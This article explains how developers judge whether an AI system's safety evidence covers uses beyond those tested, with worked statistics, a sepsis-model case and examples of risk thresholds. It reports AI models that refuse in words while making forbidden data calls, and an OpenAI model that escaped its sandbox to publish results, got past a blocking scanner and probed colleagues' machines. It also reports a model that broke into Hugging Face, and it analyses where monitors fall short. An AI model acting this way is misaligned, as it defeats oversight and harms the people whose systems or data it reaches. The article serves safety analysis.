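# Using AI systems beyond the tasks on which their safety was tested: how developers decide that a method is good enough

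## What it means to have tested a system's safety, and how use goes beyond the tests

Developers test the safety of an AI system on a limited set of tasks, but they, their business customers and the public then use it for a wider set. Somebody has to decide whether the test results still apply. The problem is greatest with large language models, which produce text and which developers now routinely connect to tools such as databases, web browsers and payment systems. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse harmful requests and confirms in chat that it does. A drug maker then connects the model to its clinical records and lets it handle requests on its own. The company tested what the model writes but not which records it fetches.

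Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, simulated this kind of situation with mock tools. In one pharmaceutical scenario, a model wrote "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols" and, in the same exchange, called the tools that retrieve and export the protected data. They tested six leading models of February 2026, mostly with prompts meant to talk a model out of its rules. All six sometimes refused in words but made the forbidden call anyway. Even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times in roughly 4,500 runs. They judged refusals by the model's last message, so in some of these runs the model may have fetched the data before refusing, which is arguably a smaller fault but still involves a forbidden call.

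### The terms

An *alignment technique* is a training or oversight method meant to make a model act as its developers and users intend. Examples include refusal training and using a second model to review the first one's actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. An *evaluation* is a systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or likely effects, before or after release.

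A *safeguard* is any measure that reduces the chance of a failure or the harm it causes. Safeguards include training, filters, monitoring and limits on access. The term is broader than "alignment technique" because a safeguard can work without changing the model. Cartagena and Teixeira also ran their scenarios with software that blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. Under neutral instructions, the software reduced leaks in all six models by 6 to 31 percentage points. The models still attempted forbidden calls about as often as without it, although the experiment could have missed a deterrent effect smaller than about 10 points.

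*Internal deployment* means that the developer's staff use a model for real work, and *external deployment* means that people or organisations outside the developer use it. Internal use usually starts earlier, and staff can give the model access to code and computing systems that no customer would share with it.

The *verified safety envelope* of a system is the range of tasks, tools, run lengths, users and capability levels for which there is test evidence of acceptable safety. The metaphor comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads that its design can bear. During a test programme, engineers use the term more narrowly, for the part of that range in which test flights have already succeeded. The aircraft may also fly well outside the tested part, but until it is flown there, engineers have only calculations to support this.

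In some branches of computer science, "verified" implies a mathematical proof. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes verification as assessing whether a system works as specified. That is closer to the meaning here, because tests support the claim of safety without proving it. The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect. Engineers can measure speed and altitude, and aerodynamics gives them good reason to expect that an aircraft that is sound at two nearby points is sound between them, but tasks have no such scale. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. Most general-purpose assistants work in such settings, so the edge of their envelope is partly a matter of judgement.

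### Why a test result holds only for conditions like those tested

A safety test is a sample. Write $f(x)$ for the probability that a system fails in situation $x$, and $P(x)$ for the share of the tests that situation $x$ made up. The failure rate that the testers measure is then an estimate of

$$R_P = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x).$$

In use the system meets the same situations in other proportions, $Q(x)$, and its failure rate becomes

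$$R_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,f(x).$$

A system's failure rate in real use can differ from its rate in testing even if the system itself doesn't change. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 ordinary questions and once in 100 requests to alter a customer's records. If record changes made up one test in a thousand, the measured rate would be about 1.1 failures in 10,000. If they make up a fifth of real use, the rate there would be about 21 in 10,000, about nineteen times the measured rate.

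A developer who knows $Q$ and has tested each kind of situation often enough can correct for this by reweighting the results. A situation that the tests left out, where $P(x)$ is zero, is harder to handle because the results contain no direct information about $f(x)$. The developer has to argue that the new situation resembles one that the tests included.

Researchers call the difference between $P$ and $Q$ *distribution shift*. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes it as systematic differences between the data on which a system trained and the data on which it is later tested, and says it is very widely documented. The same kind of difference can arise between testing and use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that the conditions of evaluation "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. Bengio and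 colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world.

In unfamiliar settings, a model can keep its skill but lose its good behaviour. This makes distribution shift a harder problem than if the two always weakened together, because a system that lost both would mostly fail by getting nothing done. The standard example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is a video game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles competently but went to the wrong spot.

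This pattern is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) applies the term only when the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, which separates the pattern from incompetence. Greater capability may fix a lack of skill, but *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that it may do nothing, or do harm, when the system is planning towards the wrong goal.

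It is less clear how much of this applies to today's language models. The 2023 review warns that failures of goal and failures of skill are often hard to tell apart, and that nobody could then show conclusively that the published examples involved a mistaken learned goal. A model that refuses in chat and then fetches the records may have no "wrong goal" in any useful sense. But the practical worry is similar for someone deciding whether to extend its use, because the model can still operate the tool in the new setting but no longer refuses.

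### Four ways in which use leaves the envelope

Sometimes the developer deliberately extends a system's use beyond what was tested. It may offer a coding assistant for legal work, or let the assistant run for a day when the tests lasted an hour. This is the easiest case to manage, because the developer knows in advance that $Q$ will change and can run new tests first.

The developer may also keep the tasks the same and replace the model with a more capable one. This changes $f$ itself, so the old results describe a different system. The old model's good record may have depended partly on what it could not do or did not persist in doing. OpenAI, for example, found that a long-running model kept trying at obstacles where earlier models had given up. Even before release, developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable, according to OpenAI's *Pacing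 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

A good score can hide this dependence. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models harmful requests together with tools for finance, healthcare, education and law. Command R 7B, a small model from Cohere, had the lowest rate of unsafe tool calls, at 11% of requests, but it called a tool on only 11% of requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Similarly, Cartagena and Teixeira found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs under neutral instructions, largely because it called no tool in 74% of runs. A successor that used tools more readily, as most customers would want, could score worse even if it were just as good at telling permitted calls from forbidden ones.

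A third way out of the envelope runs through the *deployer*, a business that builds a product on someone else's model. It can add tools, access to data or new instructions, and the developer may never hear of it. Gupta and colleagues measured what tools can do to refusals. They put each harmful request to a model in chat and again with tools available, kept only the requests that the model had refused in chat, and counted how many of those led to an unsafe tool call:

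$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

The result ranged from 10% for Command R to 52% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B under ordinary prompting. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a larger difference, with no violations in text-only chat and violation rates as high as 85% once the model had tools. Instructions also affected behaviour in Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls 73% of the time when the prompt stressed authorisation and 16% when it encouraged tool use.

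These figures may not hold in general. Gupta and colleagues tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems of 2026. Their tool prompts also named specific tools while the chat prompts did not, so the prompts differed in wording as well as in tool access. Refusal training can also reduce harmful tool use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that training on text alone cut it sharply in two models and by about 20 points in a third, though the effect did not transfer cleanly to every model.

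*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first on their own and then inside three kinds of *scaffold*, software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies. Across 60,112 scored answers, two of the scaffolds changed the pooled safety score by less than one point. The third, which splits a question into parts and merges the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. In the process, it dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The pooled scores also averaged out large differences between models. On a benchmark for *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8.

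These benchmarks scored answers for bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusal. None of them gave a model a chance to take a harmful action, so the results do not contradict the tool experiments. The results are evidence against the assumption that any new set-up makes a model less safe. The size and even the direction of the change in safety depend on the model and the task, and Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

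Finally, users bring tasks that nobody tested. No one at the developer or the deployer decides on this, and often no one notices. Subject matter alone can greatly change how a model behaves. Under the same neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 98% of Cartagena and Teixeira's personnel scenarios but in only 49% of those about computer infrastructure (about 126 runs each). A developer who had tested only the personnel scenarios would have greatly overestimated how often the model avoids forbidden calls in infrastructure tasks.

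These changes tend to happen together. For example, a deployer might add access to email while the developer updates the underlying model and a user asks for something new. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that benchmarks may leave out combinations of components as well as single tools, users and permissions. A safeguard that passed its tests may therefore never have been tried in the set-up in which people rely on it.

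### Capability, safety and evidence of safety

People arguing about whether to use a system for a new task often confuse three questions: whether the system can do the task, whether it is safe on the task, and whether there is evidence that it is safe.

Capability is usually the easiest property to establish. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that we can learn little about when a system will attempt a task, or how reliably it will succeed, just from showing that it can complete the task. A model competent enough to draft excellent contracts and send them out may still send a confidential one to the wrong party.

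Safety is a fact about a system in a particular setting. Bengio and colleagues define it as being unlikely to cause harm, through misuse or malfunction, and a system is safe or unsafe in this sense whether or not anyone has tested it. A climbing rope without a test certificate may be as strong as a certified one, but it would still be foolish to hang from it over a cliff.

The evidence people have about a system's safety can change while the system stays the same. When Gringras changed otherwise identical questions from multiple choice to open-ended, measured performance on several benchmarks shifted by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, and so attributes the gap to the measurement rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety. Gringras also advises against basing a release decision on a single combined safety score, because the reliability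 of such a score was too uncertain and could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88 on a scale that ends at 1.

Developers should distinguish between a model that is incapable of a task, one that is unsafe, and one that is untested, because each calls for a different response. If the model is incapable of the task, there is little reason to use it. If tests show it to be unsafe, the developer has to change the model or add safeguards. If there is no evidence either way, as is normal for uses beyond those tested, the model may be safe, and the developer should test it or restrict its use until someone has.

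A developer that wants to use a system on an untested task first compares that task with those already tested and decides how low the failure rate must be. It then gathers evidence on whether the alignment technique carries over, including to work that people cannot easily check, and allows for the ways tests mislead. It uses this evidence to make a case for use, known as a safety case, and someone with the authority to refuse decides whether to approve it. If it is approved, the developer releases the system in stages and keeps the means to pause or withdraw it.

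## Comparing the new task with the tasks already tested

A developer can only tell whether a proposed use falls within the conditions under which it verified safety if it has written those conditions down. "We tested it on coding" is too vague because it leaves out how long the system ran, what it had access to and whether anyone was monitoring it. The most developed method for describing such conditions comes from automated driving.

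### The operational design domain

The *operational design domain* of a self-driving vehicle is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself. It typically covers road type, speed, weather, time of day and traffic. In 2021, for example, Mercedes-Benz won German approval for a system that drives the car in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway, at up to 60 km/h. The company only had to show that the system could cope with those conditions.

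In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared method for validating vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft rules required manufacturers to describe the conditions the system was designed to operate in (its operational design domain), show that they had validated it sufficiently for its intended scope, monitor vehicles on the road, and report safety-relevant events to the authorities.

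Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed the same approach for AI systems in general, with developers assessing a general-purpose model separately for each intended use. Khlaaf argues that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without reference to the conditions of use, and that a general-purpose model has too many possible applications for its risks to be assessed this way. Aviation regulators avoid the problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no standard procedure for a "generic" vehicle.

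Khlaaf's description of a use covers the application, the people involved, the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors list what could go wrong in each combination of these. For example, if a skin-cancer classifier learned from images that underrepresented some groups, considering health, training data and race together should lead assessors to the risk that it will miss cancers on darker skin. The scheme includes no method for estimating how likely each hazard is. It also has no category for how long a system runs or whether anyone can undo its actions. These factors probably mattered less in 2023, when people used language models mostly to answer questions.

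*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to *agents*, language models that carry out tasks with tools or robots. An agent's domain covers what it is permitted to do as well as what it is able to do. A hospital robot may be able to cross a crowded corridor, but if hospital policy forbids this at that hour, crossing is outside the robot's domain and the safety guarantees that depend on the domain no longer hold. Permission can also be conditional, so a badly lit corridor counts as inside the domain if the robot stays below a set speed. The paper also takes from automated driving the *minimal risk condition*, a safe state planned in advance for when the system leaves its domain. For an agent, this could mean restricting its plan or handing over to a person.

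An agent may be less able than a car to detect that it has left its domain. A car can often detect rain or the end of a motorway, but there may be no clear sign that a bug fix has turned into a different task. The paper acknowledges the related problem that the check on whether the agent is inside its domain may become unreliable as conditions drift from those of the original certification.

### Writing down the envelope of an AI agent

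One of the seven things that matter most for an agent is the kind of task, which should be specific enough for the tests to cover it reasonably well. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates agents built for one domain from general-purpose agents, which have broadly useful tools and an open-ended set of tasks. An airline's customer-support agent, for example, may only be able to look up tickets, issue refunds and handle similar reservation tasks, so its developer can list almost everything it could do. An agent that controls a whole computer could do far too many things to list, so its developer has to describe the tasks that were tested and treat all others as untested.

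The developer should also record the length of the run and the agent's tools and access, including passwords, network connections and other people's files. The record should separate what the agent is allowed to access from what it could access if it tried, because a barrier that stopped one model may not stop a more persistent one.

Stakes are how bad a failure could be, and reversibility is whether anyone could undo it. An action should count as reversible only if somebody has tried the method of undoing it and found that it works. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, recommends that agents take irreversible actions only with explicit human authorisation or a verifiable way to roll them back. Its examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting files, dropping databases, making outside payments and sending critical emails.

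The remaining three are how well people can check the results, the capability of the model, and the users. The developer should note who checks the work, when they do so, and whether they could recognise a bad result. For capability, it should record the model's exact version and its test scores. Users differ in skill and in intent. A company's own engineers may notice a strange result that a member of the public would accept, and they are less likely to try to misuse the system.

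Suppose a company has tested a coding agent in supervised sessions of 30 minutes. It now proposes to let the agent work unattended for two days, with access to the network. The comparison might look like this:

| | Tested use | Proposed use | Evidence that no longer applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Bug fixes and small features in one company's code | Large rewrites of the same code | Failure rates measured on small jobs |
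| Length of run | Up to 30 minutes | Up to 48 hours | Findings that the agent keeps to its instructions until the end of a run |
| Tools and access | Code editor and test programs, with no network | The same tools, plus the network | Tests in which the agent had no way to send data out, download code or contact other systems |
| Stakes and reversibility | Changes to a copy of the code, which an engineer can discard | Changes to the copy, and possibly messages, uploads and changes to outside services | Estimates of the worst damage, and proof that discarding the copy undoes everything |
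| Checking of results | An engineer watches every step and can stop the agent | An engineer reviews the finished work after two days | Failure rates that depended on the engineer stepping in |
| Capability of the model | Current version | Same version | None |
| Users | The company's own engineers | The same engineers | None |

If an engineer stopped the agent whenever it was about to make a mistake, the supervised sessions may have ended without harm, but they don't show what the agent would have done alone. The company can partly correct for this by reviewing its logs and counting every intervention as a possible failure.

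Two days is 96 times as long as half an hour, so even a small chance of failure per half hour adds up. The company also cannot assume that this chance stays the same throughout the run. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, which would make the second day riskier than the first.

Filling in the table row by row can also hide the effect of changes made together. The company might test the agent for two days without the network, then for half an hour with it, and find no problem in either test. It would still not have tested an agent that has network access for two days. Testing every combination is impractical, since seven dimensions with only three settings each give $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations. The company should therefore test the exact combination it proposes to use, or bring the proposal closer to what it has tested, for example by limiting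 the network to a few approved sites and having an engineer review the work every few hours.

### OpenAI's long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published an account of a model that had similarly gone beyond the conditions covered by its tests. The company had built the model to work on its own for very long periods. About two months before publishing the account, it had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed only limited internal use and monitored that use, but the model still behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

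In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. It had instructions to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them to a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. To do so, it had to get out of its *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to block outside access. According to OpenAI, the model took an hour to find a way out. A 30-minute test that checked only the outcome would therefore not have revealed the escape.

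OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The harm was slight, but it could have been serious if the submission had contained confidential data, and closing the submission would not have undone it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When an automated scanner blocked its first attempt, it found a way past the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that checking actions one at a time was no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies, similarly warns that software may block unsafe single actions without establishing that the whole task is safe.

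OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new evaluations from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows an entire run and can pause it and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. Finally, it gave users an easier way to inspect what the model had done.

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. On this basis, it restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

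This is fairly weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a serious failure. OpenAI gives neither the number of cases nor the share that the monitor caught, and finding no serious misses means little if there were few cases. A monitor that misses one serious failure in ten would still catch all of ten independent serious failures about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$), and all of thirty about 4% of the time. OpenAI also doesn't give the false alarm rate, which matters because a monitor that paused every run would catch every failure but be useless.

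The choice of cases matters even more than their number. All of them came from failures that OpenAI already knew about, and OpenAI does not say whether it kept them separate from the cases it used to design the safeguards. If it didn't, the replay may overstate how well the safeguards work on other cases. Even with separate cases, the replay could not show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure, and such a failure was the reason for the pause. OpenAI also notes that the model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environment.

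The judgement of "low severity" is also open to dispute. In one miss that OpenAI lists, the model, for no good reason, explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on the machine, but the command timed out. Little harm followed in either case, but this was partly luck. Someone deciding whether to extend the model's use should also ask what the same behaviour would do on a machine used for more important work.

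In OpenAI's favour, it restored only limited access for its own staff, under monitoring and with the ability to pause again, so a mistake would probably have done less harm than in a public release. The test cases came from real use, so they were more realistic than invented ones. OpenAI also found that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in production, although it published no figures for this. The weeks without a serious incident add some support, but only to the extent that the monitor would have detected one. This evidence may be enough for a limited and reversible step, but it would be far too little for a general release.

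In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but objected to its decision to restore access. He argued that the new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to get round its restrictions and do not remove its motivation to try. He also doubted that forgetting instructions was the real problem, and noted that OpenAI did not explain how it would catch behaviour it had not anticipated. OpenAI did report that its memory training kept the model aligned through longer runs. But the replay measured how well the safeguards caught misbehaviour, so it provides little evidence about how often the model would misbehave without them.

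For this reason, the record of an envelope should include the safeguards in place during the tests. The replay is evidence about this model with this monitor, but it is little evidence about the same model in a product without the monitor. Even inside OpenAI, the company has since kept adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often. It says the adjustments have not weakened the safeguards, but does not mention a second replay.

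### The Epic sepsis model

A hospital that buys a prediction model also has to decide whether tests done elsewhere apply to its own patients. This is easier for the hospital than for a company with a coding agent, because the model has one narrow purpose and the hospital can compare its predictions with what happened to the patients. Even so, hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it performed much worse in some of them than in its developer's figures.

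The developer was Epic Systems, which sells software for medical records. A common measure of how well such a model tells patients apart is the *area under the curve* (AUC). Ignoring ties, it is

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(\text{a patient with sepsis scores higher than a patient without}),$$

with one patient drawn at random from each group. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Epic reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83, based on three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system and found 0.63. It missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

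Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as a correct prediction. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a stricter clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had already intervened. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition less meaningful to hospitals and patients. Both the patients and the definition of success had changed, so the new hospital alone can't explain the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures.

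Results from other hospitals also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests, from slightly worse than guessing to as good as Epic's best figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and got 0.65, but found that almost all the variation between them reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital could therefore learn little from the average about how well the model would work on its own patients.

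In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 227,000 hospital visits in four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. All four systems had adjusted the new version beforehand, so the study does not show how it performs without this step.

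The study also found large differences between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's setting. At the 60% setting, only 13% to 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, depending on the site. Epic also advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if no blood count is available, which in effect limits the model's operational design domain. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell outside that limit.

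Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the model on its own patients before relying on it. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

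## Deciding how low the failure rate must be

A hospital that has tested the sepsis model on its own patients still has to decide whether the result is good enough. If only one alert in five is correct, nurses will spend a lot of time on false alarms, but catching sepsis earlier may be worth it. Statistics alone can't settle this, so somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the level of risk, failure or capability at which the decision changes. It is better to choose it before the results come in. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable.

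### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's own rules call for stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys such a model. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra has reached this level in cybersecurity.

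The best reason for using capability thresholds is that developers can find out what a model can do much more easily than they can estimate the chance that someone will do harm with it. That chance also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now.

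The main objection to capability thresholds is that capability is only a rough guide to risk. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely this was. A threshold chosen this way may be too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it. Companies may also unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk when they set thresholds for different capabilities, such as hacking and persuasion.

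A capability threshold also works only if the developer notices that a model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage so as not to rely on those assessments alone. OpenAI had a more serious problem when one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

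To reduce the danger of underestimating a model, developers can treat it as having crossed the threshold unless tests can rule that out. OpenAI has sometimes done this, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The drawback is that some safeguards will be unnecessary.

### Absolute limits on risk

A capability threshold determines when a developer needs safeguards. To decide how well those safeguards must work, the developer needs a limit on the risk that remains. A *risk threshold* sets this limit as the highest combination of likelihood and severity of harm that the organisation will accept.

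Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

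An absolute limit is attractive because it applies to the harm itself, and because a company that sets it in advance can't easily change it to suit the results. It also lets a company compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and put its safety work where it helps most.

However, nobody can yet estimate the largest risks from AI reliably. Koessler and colleagues point out that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that how AI systems work and why they fail is poorly understood. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about hostile groups. A strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One partial remedy is to break a danger such as a biological attack into stages and have different people estimate the risk at each stage.

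Even with better data, people may not agree on the limit. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across industries and countries, a 100,000-fold difference. Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have worked them out systematically.

A limit also means little unless its scope is clear. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch, and later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk barely changed, from 90 to 100 in a million, even though the new limit is about three times each old one. A developer that announces a limit should say which harms it covers, over what period, and whether it applies to one model or to all of its models.

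Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but should not rely on the limits alone while risk estimates remain so uncertain. This is sensible for rare catastrophes but less persuasive for failures that happen often enough to measure, such as wrong refunds or forbidden requests for data. Developers have little excuse for not setting limits on those.

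### Comparing with something else

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking whether a system is at least as safe as an alternative, such as the previous model, a person doing the same work, or not deploying the system.

Comparing a model with its predecessor is easy and fairly robust. The developer runs both models on the same tests, so tests that are too easy will understate both failure rates. But small increases can compound over successive releases. Suppose a company accepts any model whose failure rate is at most 10% higher than its predecessor's. After ten releases the rate could be 2.6 times the original ($1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$), even though every release met the standard. The company can prevent this by always comparing with the same reference model. Even then, an unchanged failure rate can lead to more harm, because users tend to trust a more capable model with more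 important work.

Comparing the system with a person makes sense when a person would otherwise do the task. It would be strange to reject a model that misses 20% of sepsis cases if the doctors it assists miss 40% without it. But a model can be riskier than doctors with the same failure rate, because its copies can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it at the same time, while doctors' mistakes vary. A model may also fail in ways that the doctors using it don't expect and have no routine for catching.

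Comparing deployment with not deploying gives the *marginal risk*, the risk that the system adds. A model that repeats dangerous instructions adds little risk if anyone can find them in a library. Koessler and colleagues favour this comparison for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but want companies to state the increase in absolute terms. The same percentage increase means many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

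It is hard to say what would exist without the system, especially when other companies are releasing similar ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company takes its competitors' expected models as given, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic allow for arguments of this type. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the reduction doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions do restrict OpenAI, but the last one ties its minimum safeguards to those of a less careful competitor.

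Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to acknowledging when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone else's. If Anthropic relies on marginal risk when the industry's overall risk is high, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors and an account of the benefits of going ahead.

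### Weighing costs and benefits

Every threshold above zero accepts some harm for the sake of some benefit, so there is a case for doing the weighing openly. In the simplest case, a successful task is worth $B$ and a failure costs $H$. Using the system is worthwhile on average if its failure rate $p$ satisfies

$$(1-p)B > pH, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If a task is worth \$2 and a failure costs \$5,000, the system breaks even at about 1 failure in 2,500. If a failure could destroy records worth \$10 million, it breaks even at about 1 in 5 million. The same model can therefore be good enough for one use and far from good enough for another, so the description of a task's envelope should include its stakes and reversibility.

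The formula doesn't account for who gains and who loses. The developer and its customers get most of the benefit from a model, but victims of a cyberattack it made easier may never have used it. The benefits are also hard to measure. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated benefits from company revenue, and note that revenue would miss many benefits of AI, such as fundamental scientific advances. When $H$ is uncertain by a factor of a thousand, as it may be for a catastrophe, the result is uncertain by the same factor.

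Safeguards also use resources. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% more computing power and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Whether the monitoring is worth the extra computing power depends on how much harm a model could do in half an hour, so the answer should differ between a chatbot and an agent with network access.

### How companies word their standards

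At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They could define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 developers with published safety policies and says such policies are meant to keep risks "at an acceptable level". METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and helped invent these policies.

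None of the three best-known companies has expressed its overall standard as a probability:

| Company | Its standard for going ahead | What a number would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How likely severe harm may still be |
| Anthropic | Recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that serious harm will not become significantly more likely | How large an increase is significant, and how confident the developer must be |
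| Google DeepMind | "Explicit determinations of risk acceptability" | What level of risk is acceptable |

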